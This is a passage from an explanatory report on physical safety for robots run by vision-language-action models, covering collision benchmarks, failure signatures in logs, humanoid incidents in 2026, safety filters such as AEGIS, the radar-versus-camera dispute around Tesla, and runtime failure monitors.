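| π0 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 38.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
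| VLA-JEPA | 52.7 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 |

π0.5, made by the company Physical Intelligence, did best overall. It also completed 83% to 89% of the runs with a simulated person, so reaching around things was harder for it than handing them over or working beside someone.

Most of π0.5's failures did not involve a collision. With unfamiliar hands, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs, collided in 10.0%, and failed in some other way in 38.7%. Cui and colleagues describe arms that halted, swung back and forth until time ran out, or moved into positions they could not get out of. Collisions matter far more than other failures to someone working beside the robot, but a success rate does not distinguish between them.

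Seven of the eight policies did better with a moving hand than with a still one. Each level has its own five tasks, so this result does not show that moving hands are easier to avoid. A hand on a fixed path may also leave the robot's way clear for part of the run. To measure the effect of movement, a tester would have to run the same task with the hand still and then moving.

The training data made a large difference to collisions. Without fine-tuning on the simulated tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 80.3%, and both succeeded in fewer than 1%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles raised π0.5's success rate to 18.7%, but it still collided in 60.3% of runs, as one would expect from behaviour cloning, because such demonstrations teach the arm to take the direct route.

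More demonstrations of avoidance reduced collisions, though with diminishing effect. When Cui and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500, π0.5's collision rate with unfamiliar hands fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 20.0% to 11.7% in a similar test. CuRobo, a conventional motion planner, had no collisions and succeeded in 87.0% of runs, so most of the tasks could be done without contact. But CuRobo received exact positions from the simulator and did not have to find the hand in a camera image.

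The hands and people in LIBERO-Safety do not react to the robot or behave unpredictably, and the simulator leaves out hardware delays. Cui and colleagues also report one case with a real robot arm running π0. They told it to move a blue bowl onto a white plate, with a fragile bottle standing in the direct path. The arm took that path and knocked the bottle over.

### Shifted cameras, lighting and object positions

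A robot's surroundings change after testing, such as when someone bumps the camera mount, afternoon sun reaches the table, or a colleague puts the tray on the other side. Cui and colleagues tested the fully trained π0.5 under one such change at a time, in the task with fixed obstacles on a table.

| Change | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7% | 4.7% |
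| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Surface textures and lighting | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Robot's starting position | 60.3% | 4.7% |
| Positions of the objects | 56.3% | 6.3% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |

Measuring only the success rate would have missed an increase in collisions. Rearranging the objects lowered the success rate by less than two points but more than doubled the collision rate. With a different camera viewpoint, the success rate rose slightly, but collisions still increased.

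However, if each figure rests on 150 runs, as in the main tests, an increase from 2.7% to 6.3% is a rise from about four collisions to nine or ten, and chance could explain much of it. π0.5 had also trained on demonstrations with varied camera positions, lighting and layouts, so moving the camera could affect a policy trained with one fixed camera much more.

Zhang and colleagues found larger drops on a real two-armed robot doing four household tasks: wiping a plate, putting a sponge into a pot, unzipping a bag and folding a pair of shorts. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 72.3% of trials on average when the objects lay roughly where they had been in training. Its success rate fell to 66.8% when the objects were moved, and to 58.5% with unfamiliar objects in new positions. The success rate of ACT, a small policy trained from scratch for each task and without language input, fell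 from 48.3% to 17.8% and then to 5.5%.

The published rates call for some caution because many are odd percentages, although Zhang and colleagues report 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and setting, which should give only even ones. They kept the lighting constant on the real robot. In simulation, they changed the lighting, moved the objects and added a distracting item all at once. π0's success rate at picking up a cube of a given colour fell by two to five percentage points, but it is impossible to tell how much of that drop came from the lighting.

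A test with changed conditions also needs a baseline that the policy can pass. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested Octo-Small, a compact VLA, in 68 simulated scenarios, and the policy failed all of them. Under varied lighting, 3 of its 10 failures were collisions, compared with 2 of 7 under standard lighting. Since the policy did no better under standard lighting, its failures under varied lighting don't show that the lighting change caused them.

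Model rankings do not carry over well from one study to another. In LIBERO-Safety, OpenVLA-OFT avoided fixed obstacles on the table in 65.3% of runs, compared with 0.7% for π0. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a real robot, π0 averaged 72.3% in familiar conditions and OpenVLA-OFT averaged 13.0%. Differences in training explain at least some of this reversal. Cui and colleagues trained π0 for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, a total of just under a million examples, but trained OpenVLA-OFT on nearly ten million. Zhang and colleagues trained π0 on each task separately but trained OpenVLA-OFT on all the tasks together. A deployer should therefore test the exact policy that will run on the robot, with the same training and cameras, rather than rely on a model's reputation.

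### Failure types and how they look in the logs

Zhang and colleagues replayed failed trials from logs and several camera views, and sorted each failure by the earliest error that led to it. Of 180 failures, 32% began with a faulty grasp, 18% with releasing an object at the wrong moment or place, 15% with drift, and 10% with a misunderstood instruction. They attributed most of the rest to weaknesses inside the model, such as wrong estimates of depth. The published success rates imply about 1,750 failures on the real robot alone, so the 180 may not be representative.

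Trials in the study ended when the robot succeeded, ran out of time or triggered a safety stop. Timeouts and safety stops were both counted as failures, so the results do not show how often the robot hit something. Testers should log why each trial ended. A collision often appears in a robot's log as a rise in motor current while a joint falls behind its commanded position. But a robot may knock over a light glass without leaving this trace, so testers should also record video.

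The most common errors were slips in execution, in which the robot went for the right object but handled it badly. OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, RDT-1B, moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time and then missed, sometimes by less than a centimetre. In the simulation, π0 sometimes approached a cube at a slightly wrong angle and pushed it instead of gripping it. The same error with a full cup near the edge of a table can hurt someone.

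The gripper's own readings reveal many slips. In an empty grasp, the gripper receives a command to close, its fingers close farther than the object's width would allow, and its motor meets little resistance. When an object slips out later, the fingers suddenly move closer together and the measured load drops, although the command is still to stay closed. If the robot lets go too early, the command to open comes before the video shows the object resting on anything.

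Drift develops more slowly, as small errors in the robot's estimate of where things are add up, especially while an arm or a fold of cloth hides part of the scene. In one trial, the robot folded the shorts imperfectly and its later movements strayed further from where the cloth lay. In logs of drift, no single command looks wrong and the joints follow their commands accurately. To find drift, an investigator has to compare the point the gripper is heading for with the object's position in the video and look for a gap that widens over time.

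A robot that picks the wrong object may leave no physical trace of the error. When told to put a sponge into a pot, one policy began to wipe the dish instead, a routine it had learned from other demonstrations. Cui and colleagues likewise saw arms make firm, collision-free grasps of a similar-looking object next to the right one. The motor readings look the same as in a success. The mistake can be found only by comparing the video with the instruction, so a log without the instruction's exact wording is of little use for detecting it.

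Longer instructions can also make a robot worse at an action it otherwise performs well. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, π0 picked up a blue cube about 75% of the time when told only to pick it up, but about 35% of the time when told to put it on top of a red cube. A policy that passes a test of single actions may therefore need retesting with the longer instructions users will give it.

### Stale commands from a remote server

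Large VLAs often need more computing power than a robot can carry, so the robot sends its camera images to a server and receives action chunks back. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis that tested this setup on a small robot arm, describes how the arm keeps moving while the server computes the next chunk. By the time the chunk arrives, the object may no longer be where the image showed it. Tests that run the policy without the network miss this failure.

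The age of a command is the time between the capture of the image behind it and its execution:

age = t_execution − t_capture

Suppose an image takes 0.05 s to reach the server, the model needs 0.1 s, and the reply takes another 0.05 s. If the robot immediately starts a 0.5 s chunk of commands, it executes the first command 0.2 s after the image was taken and the last almost 0.7 s after. An extra 0.3 s of network delay would raise the last figure to almost 1.0 s. By the earlier arithmetic, every extra 0.1 s adds 26 cm to the separation needed between a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it.

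A log of commands and joint positions can look normal while this happens, because the motors carry out each command on time. Engineers need to store the capture time of the source image with every chunk, using synchronised clocks on the robot and the server. They can then plot the age of each command and check whether it was unusually high just before the robot hit something. The thesis also describes waits between chunks, which appear in the log as gaps with no new command available.

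Commands queued before a missed grasp can make the error worse. If the gripper closes on nothing, the queue may still contain the commands for lifting and carrying, so the arm completes the whole movement empty. In the log, the carrying motion continues although the gripper's readings show that it holds nothing.

In the thesis's test of this, people interfered in a scripted way to make the gripper miss. π0.5 then completed 32% of its tasks, and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, completed 40%. With added software that detected the empty grasp, discarded the queued commands, moved the arm back and requested a new chunk of commands, the rates rose to 100% for π0.5 and 82% for SmolVLA. The test does not separate the benefit of discarding old commands from the benefit of trying again.

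### Humanoid incidents in 2026

In early June 2026, a video spread online of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicking a small boy during a show in Xinjiang, in north-western China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* cites a report in the Chinese newspaper Shanghai Daily that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff were slow to respond. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. Lim's Asia Business Daily article, reposted on an internet forum, cites a 5 June report by the Korean news agency Yonhap.

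Press accounts differ on how the robot was controlled. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) alludes to remote control, and Lim describes shows in which robots perform programmed moves. Both could be true, since an operator can start a recorded routine remotely. Neither account mentions a foundation model choosing the kick from camera images, so the incident shows the physical hazard of a humanoid near a crowd but isn't evidence about a model's perception.

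The robot could be dangerous without malfunctioning. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) relays engineers' claim that the robot was functioning "as intended". Libero Quotidiano's *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* notes that there were no barriers and the robot was too close to the audience. It adds that the robot froze after the kick and speculates that a motion sensor stopped it, but the routine could also have ended or an operator could have stopped the robot.

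The G1 weighs about 32 kg, according to Ta Nea. Lim puts the force of its kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kg object. That figure is a poor guide to the force of an impact, which depends on how fast the leg is moving and how quickly the body stops it. If 2 kg of leg moving at 4 m/s stops within 3 cm, the average force is 2 × 4² / (2 × 0.03), or about 530 newtons. These inputs are assumptions, but they show why organisers should not treat 100 newtons as an upper limit.

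Other incidents in 2026 also happened in front of audiences:

- In a case that drew attention in February, a G1 lost its balance and hit a man in the face, causing bleeding. Ta Nea reproduces a social media post claiming that the robot kicked him while trying to stand up, which its training had taught it to do at any cost. Ta Nea's own text has the robot hitting him as it fell.
- In March, a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi province and injured a child, according to Lim.
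- In May, a robot fell over at a school sports day in Xinjiang and kept kicking while the performers around it backed away. NDTV writes that the number of people had confused it, but offers no evidence for that cause.
- On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X failed a side flip at an event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) mentions no injuries, and Unitree had not commented three days later.

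Better cameras would not stop a humanoid from losing its balance and then thrashing about, which is a different problem from failing to recognise a person. Tests of humanoids should therefore include falls and attempts to stand up, and should measure how far the robot can reach in every direction, since spectators may be standing within that range.

There is very little public information about injuries caused by VLA-controlled robots. None of these reports identifies such an injury, and most do not name the robot's software. VLA-controlled robots may still have hurt people, because an injury in a factory or a home may never reach the news, and a reporter working from a video cannot see which program moved the arm. Calculating an injury rate would also require knowing how many hours these robots have spent within reach of people.

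## Adding protection that does not rely on the model being right

Training on avoidance made π0.5 much less likely to hit things in LIBERO-Safety, but it still collided in 10% of runs with unfamiliar hands. A deployer who cannot get that figure low enough has to add something that prevents the injury even when the policy is wrong. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together:

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(protection fails | policy fails)

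The last term is the probability that the protection fails when the policy has failed. Suppose each fails in one task out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, the two fail together in one task out of 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as glare on a camera that both depend on, they fail together about 11 times as often.

A fatal crash in 2016 involved a common-cause failure of this kind, in which one perception error kept both the driving software and the emergency brake from responding. A Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, struck the side of a trailer crossing the road. By Tesla's account, which Teslarati relays, the cameras did not distinguish the trailer's white side from the bright sky, so the car did not brake automatically.

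The table lists the usual protections, starting with those that depend least on a correct reading of the scene.

| Protection | What it has to detect | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with a switched gate | An open gate | Anyone already inside, and places where nobody can put a fence |
| Speed cap | The robot's own speed | Slow crushing and trapping |
| Force and pressure limits | Contact | Sharp or hot objects, heavy or fast robots |
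| Area scanner | Anything inside a set zone | Hands above or below the scanned plane |
| Automatic emergency braking | An obstacle on a collision course | Obstacles it misses or detects late |
| Safety filter | The position and shape of each obstacle, sometimes its identity | Whatever its perception gets wrong |

### Fences, speed caps and force limits

A fence protects people without the robot having to perceive them. A switch on the gate cuts power to the motors when someone opens it, so while the gate is shut and nobody is inside, the model's mistakes cannot make the robot hit anyone. However, the fence also prevents people and robots from sharing a task, which rules it out for most homes, shops and streets.

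A speed cap works without a fence if it is enforced by a separate safety controller that reads the joint sensors and overrides the policy. Instructing the policy to "move slowly" is not enough, because it may not follow the instruction. In the earlier example of a robot that executes half-second action chunks, lowering its top speed from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s cuts the separation it needs from 2.8 m to about 1.5 m. Most of the remaining distance is needed because the person is walking, and no limit on the robot can reduce that part. The lower speed also cuts the energy of an impact to a sixteenth.

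Some robots may touch people as long as the contact stays gentle. Their controllers compare the torque in each joint with the torque that the planned movement should require, and stop the arm when the difference suggests that it has hit something. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body. For a hand that the robot squeezes against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons. For a brief blow from which the hand can recoil, it is twice that. The specification models such a blow as a collision with a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

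v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

Here F_max is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, m_h its mass and m_r the moving mass of the robot. With 10 kg of moving robot, the specification's values allow about 1.4 m/s against a free hand but only 0.6 m/s against the chest, because the hand is light and the blow pushes it away. A hand lying on a table cannot move away, so if an engineer treats it as immovable and applies the lower force limit, the same formula gives about 0.16 m/s. The robot reaching for the mug would have to move no faster than that wherever it might press a hand against the table.

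Pressure needs a limit separate from the force limit because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. A hundred newtons spread over a 20 cm² pad produce 5 N/cm², but on the 0.1 cm² tip of a screwdriver they produce 1,000 N/cm². A deployer therefore has to assess the robot together with whatever it holds, including objects that no force limit makes safe, such as a knife or a cup of boiling water.

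Force limits can protect well against recognition errors. If the policy mistakes a hand for a cloth, the joint torque still rises when the arm touches it. But the response begins only after contact. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² travels another 25 cm before it stops, so the method suits light and slow machines.

### Scanners and emergency braking

An area scanner acts before contact. It sweeps an infrared laser beam through a flat sector and times the reflections to detect anything inside a zone that an engineer has drawn. If it detects something, it switches off a signal and the robot stops. The scanner does not identify objects, so the child with the cardboard box, whom a perception network might miss, triggers the stop just as an adult or an empty box would.

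Because the scanner is wired to the brakes, the robot's action chunks no longer add to the separation it needs. A scanner certified to Performance Level d, a common grade for industrial robots, must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. That figure covers faults in the device, but not the risk that the engineer drew the zone too small. A scanner mounted at shin height also will not detect an arm that reaches over a table. The scanner stops the robot for every passing trolley, which gives the operators a reason to shrink the zone.

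Cars cannot stop for every object nearby, so automatic emergency braking has to judge whether a collision is coming, which makes it more dependent on perception than a scanner. It also has to brake early enough. To avoid a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v that can brake at a must start braking at least v/(2a) before it would reach the obstacle at that speed. At 7 m/s², that is 1.0 s at 50 km/h and 2.0 s at 100 km/h. Two seconds before impact, most drivers would still brake or steer round the obstacle themselves, so a system that brakes this early will often do so needlessly. If the system waits until one second before impact, a car travelling at 100 km/h will still hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

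Needless braking is also dangerous, since the driver behind may not expect it. NHTSA (2022) investigated unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and had received 758 reports by May 2022. Such pressure leads designers to make cars brake later and less often, and sometimes not at all. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash notes that the Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg had factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

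The United States will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles from 2029, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Jalopnik suggests that it might have prevented some of the nine low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating. That depends on the sensors, because the same fog or glare would have affected a braking system that used the same cameras as Tesla's FSD.

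### How a control barrier function works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that engineers define so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how abruptly the filter acts. For a robot moving straight towards a stationary object at distance d, with a required minimum of d_min, the natural choice is h = d − d_min. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the rule becomes

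v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 2 per second, d = 0.5 m and d_min = 0.2 m, the speed limit is 0.6 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.3 m and to zero at 0.2 m. A robot that always moves at the limit starts 30 cm from d_min, is 4 cm from it after one second, and in theory never reaches it.

In three dimensions, many commands usually satisfy the rule. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command, u_policy, by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² over all permitted commands u. Moving sideways past the object does not reduce the distance, so the filter leaves that part of the command unchanged and removes only the part that points at the object.

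All of this assumes that d is right. If a depth camera overestimates a true distance of 0.5 m by 0.15 m, the filter uses 0.65 m and permits 0.9 m/s, 50% more than it should. If the error stays constant, the robot stops when the measured distance is 0.2 m and the true distance is 0.05 m. With a constant error of more than 0.2 m, the robot can hit the object. A proportional error is less dangerous because it shrinks as the robot gets closer. A camera that overestimates every distance by 30% also leads the filter to permit 0.9 m/s at 0.5 m, but the robot stops about 0.15 m from the object. If the software misses the object, the filter has no d to use and sets no limit.

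An exact distance is still not sufficient. A robot that follows the limit has to slow down at a rate of α·v, which is 1.2 m/s² in the example, and a worn brake or a heavy load may make that impossible. The simple rule also assumes that the object stays where it is. If a person approaches at speed v_h, the robot's own speed must satisfy

v ≤ α(d − d_min) − v_h

For someone who is half a metre away and walks at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −1.0 m/s, so the robot would have to retreat at 1.0 m/s. The rule would allow it to stand still only if the person were at least a metre away. Filters for work near people therefore include reaction time, braking and human movement in h. The method for ISO 10218 described earlier does this by predicting the distance over the whole stop.

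### AEGIS: a filter for vision-language-action models

An ordinary barrier function treats everything near the robot as an obstacle, so it is useless for a robot that has to pick things up. The filter has to distinguish the target, such as a mug, from obstacles, such as a milk carton. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents AEGIS, a system that uses a VLM to make this distinction. It can be added to an existing VLA without retraining.

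AEGIS first gives GLM-4.5V, a general-purpose VLM, an image of the workspace and the instruction, with a prompt to identify the most critical obstacle other than the robot. Its output is a colour and a type, such as "red milk carton", preferably from a fixed list. GroundingDINO, a network that locates objects from a written description, then searches the image for that phrase, and AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence. Two depth sensors, one in front and one behind, turn that region of the image into a cloud of points in space.

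AEGIS next discards stray points, including the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud, and keeps the largest cluster. It fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points and another around the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. At each step, the filter calculates the permitted command closest to the VLA's own. The calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle, but that figure almost certainly excludes GLM-4.5V's response time.

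Hu and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, either near the target or directly in the arm's path. It has 32 scenarios, each run 50 times. A collision does not end a run. The table compares π0.5 with and without AEGIS when the policy controls both the position and the rotation of the gripper. Collision rates are 100% minus the published share of collision-free runs.

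| Task group | Collisions, π0.5 alone | Collisions, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.0% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 80.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 82.0% | 28.7% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Without the filter, π0.5 often knocked over an obstacle, which then sometimes hid the object the robot was supposed to fetch. This is why fewer collisions also led to more successes. The table does not show the safe success rate, the share of all runs that succeed without a collision, because a run can count as a success despite a collision. However, the rate can be bounded. For AEGIS it was at least 36.4%, even if every run with a collision succeeded. For π0.5 alone it was at most 17.1%, the share of runs without a collision. AEGIS therefore at least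 doubled the safe success rate.

The filter did better still when Hu and colleagues restricted the policy to moving the gripper without rotating it: collisions fell from 81.3% to 22.1%. OpenVLA-OFT, which they tested without a filter, collided in 80.5% to 94.0% of the runs in each group of the unrestricted test. (The paper's stated average for it, 5.7% of runs without a collision, does not match these figures, which average 11.3%.)

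Collisions occurred in nearly a third of runs despite the method's "guarantee". Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, but the proof holds only if the VLM has chosen the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors: choosing the wrong obstacle, putting the right one in the wrong place, or trimming the point cloud so heavily that the obstacle came out too small. For example, discarding the farthest 20% of points would take 3 cm off each end of an evenly sampled rod 30 cm long. Since α was 10 per second and commands were converted to speed by a factor of 0.2, a gripper with commands of at most 1 would slow down only in the final 2 cm before the ellipsoids touched. The loose fit of the ellipsoids adds some room, but an error of a few centimetres could use up the whole margin.

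Other collisions involve the elbow or forearm, because AEGIS constrains only the gripper. The filter can also push the arm up to clear an obstacle and move it to heights that are rare in the training data. At those heights, the VLA may behave erratically and fail to return to the task. This could explain the drop in success on the Long tasks, where the filter has more chances to intervene.

In trials on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two arrangements of obstacles, the arm hit the obstacles when the VLA controlled it alone and avoided them when AEGIS was added. Hu and colleagues present these trials as a video without collision rates, so the trials show that the method can run on hardware but give little evidence of how often it fails there.

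The filter can fail in the same situations as the policy because GLM-4.5V and π0.5, though different networks, both start from camera images of the same table. If poor light makes a hand look like a folded cloth, the VLM may name the milk carton as the obstacle. AEGIS will then keep the gripper away from the carton but won't stop it from hitting the hand. AEGIS also handles only one obstacle, so the arm has no protection against hitting a second object even when both networks recognise it. A filter that avoided every point the depth sensors reported, except those on the target, would depend less on recognition. It would still need the correct target, and it might treat a hand touching the mug as part of the mug.

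Better training may reduce collisions as much as a filter does. With a fixed obstacle on the table in LIBERO-Safety, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs before fine-tuning on avoidance and in 2.7% afterwards. The tasks differ too much from SafeLIBERO's for a direct comparison, and the two methods can be combined. The fine-tuned policy learned to take another route from the start, whereas AEGIS corrects a policy that keeps heading for the obstacle.

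### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

A filter depends on accurate measurements, so giving it a different kind of sensor can make it more independent. Whether road vehicles need more than one kind of sensor has become a public dispute. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla began leaving front radar out of its new cars in May 2021 and relies on cameras.

Using several kinds of sensor helps because fog and darkness affect each kind differently. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they scatter visible light strongly but hardly affect radar. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but its infrared pulse crosses the fog twice, going out and coming back. If fog weakens infrared about as much as visible light, then at 100 m visibility lidar receives 5% of its normal return from an object 50 m away. Jalopnik's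 claim that fog, dust and glare have little effect on either sensor is therefore more accurate for radar than for lidar.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in a post that Jalopnik quotes that Tesla turned radar off because vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. That comparison is a weak argument for relying on cameras in fog, because people crash in fog too.

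The noise argument is stronger. A radar separates two objects only if the angle between them exceeds roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With an antenna 10 cm wide, that is about 2°, or 4 m at 100 m, which is wider than a lane. The echo of a stopped lorry can merge with that of a roadside sign, and speed measurements do not separate the two objects because both approach the car at the same speed. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* also says that radar can produce false reflections and that software has to combine it with other sensors carefully.

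When radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the software needs a rule for which reading to use. The single-sensor error rates in this table are invented, and the combined rates assume independent errors.

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 0.1% |
| Radar alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Both sensors report it | 11.8% | 0.001% |

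Braking whenever either sensor reports something cuts misses to a tenth but multiplies false alarms by eleven. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses more than it would with a camera alone. A crude rule can therefore make a second sensor harmful, while a good one changes how much weight each sensor gets as conditions change. If fog raises the camera's miss rate to 60% while the radar's stays at 10%, braking on either report lowers the miss rate to 6%, and many drivers would accept some extra false alarms for that.

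The two crash records described above are of limited help in settling the matter. Tesla still fitted a front radar in 2016, yet the Model S did not brake for the white trailer. The 758 complaints about unexpected braking concern model years from before and after the switch to cameras, and NHTSA's letter does not attribute them to radar or cameras.

Musk has also conceded part of the argument in private. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he told its editor, Fred Lambert, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk maintained that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made safety less likely. Lambert replied that high-definition radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. By the formula for angles, an antenna array with an effective width of 40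 cm would separate objects a metre apart at 100 m, so higher resolution answers much of the objection about noise. The remaining questions are cost and how well Tesla could combine the radar and camera data.

A second kind of sensor helps only with errors that begin at the sensor. Waymo's car had cameras, lidar and radar, and it detected a flooded road but drove on, so more radar would not have made it stop.

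### The "Radar Saves Us" document

The best evidence would come from running the same software with and without radar on the same drives and sorting the results by weather. Tesla may have evidence like this. During the earlier stage of the investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility (now EA26002), Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title became public in July 2026, when NHTSA demanded the material behind the document.

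NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in Tesla's degradation detector and to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asked for all internal communications about why Tesla staff had produced the document, the supporting technical reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document related to any design change. In the same letter, NHTSA requested any validation Tesla did in poor visibility before or after the 2021 switch. It also asked what role each sensor has played in every version of the system since 2020, and how accurately each one measures relative speed in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

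The document's contents are not public, so Electrek goes beyond the evidence when it infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. Playtech notes that the title could be literal, ironic or tied to one narrow scenario, and that it does not prove Tesla privately considered removing radar a mistake.

Tesla had to answer by 12 August or risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks to locate and compile material for the "Radar Saves Us" request and seven others. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). It is unclear whether Tesla met that date. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way.

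The public may never be able to read a company's answer to a regulator. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the page for the earlier stage of the inquiry had 55 documents, nearly all of them either blacked out or requests from Tesla for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's 2025 replies has no public version because the company claimed confidentiality for all of it.

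### Safe states for robots that walk

A fence switch, a force limit and a scanner can all stop a fixed arm by cutting its motor power, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. A rigid pole 1.7 m tall that topples from upright can strike anyone within 1.7 m, and its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s (√(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pole's length). A humanoid would fall differently because its knees would buckle, but a scanner that cut its power whenever a person came within 1.5 m could still drop the robot on that person.

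The robot also cannot freeze its joints, because with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, a small lean doubles about every 0.2 s unless the controller corrects it. Standing still therefore requires power, working motors and balance software.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on. A humanoid can use category 2 for a short wait because it can keep balancing. For a longer stop it needs category 1, ending in a posture that stays upright without power to the motors.

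Agility Robotics, whose robots work in Amazon and Toyota facilities, built this into Digit 5, the humanoid it unveiled in September 2026. When people are near, the robot avoids them, stops or sits down, according to company statements reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The posture lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so a later loss of power should do much less harm. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

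That dependence means perception errors still matter. Tangermann reports that Digit 5 finds people with vision-based sensors and the company's own AI algorithms, so its trigger relies more on a model being right than a scanner that stops the robot for any object. Kneeling also takes time. If it took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before the robot finished, and a person who comes round a blind corner may be closer than that. The robot can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), so it may have to lower a load as well as itself.

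A controlled descent also requires working motors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises collision avoidance, mechanisms that give way on contact, and control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. It also found that standards lag behind the technology. Until tests show that a particular humanoid can sit down safely with a failed knee motor, the dependable protection against its fall is to keep people farther away than the robot's height, plus an allowance for its outstretched arms and anything it carries.

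## Detecting failure while the machine is running

A runtime monitor checks for signs that a robot's policy is failing at its task. Such failures include grasping the wrong object or carrying nothing, which a fence, a force limit or a safety filter would not stop. The monitor computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Different monitors compute the score from different evidence.

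| What the monitor watches | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and other input | An image unlike the training data | Failures in familiar scenes |
| The model's internal features | Features like those of earlier failed runs | Errors that leave the features looking normal |
| Motor commands | Jerky or hesitant movement | Smooth movement towards the wrong object |
| Disagreement between models or samples | Very different outputs for the same scene | Errors that all the outputs share |

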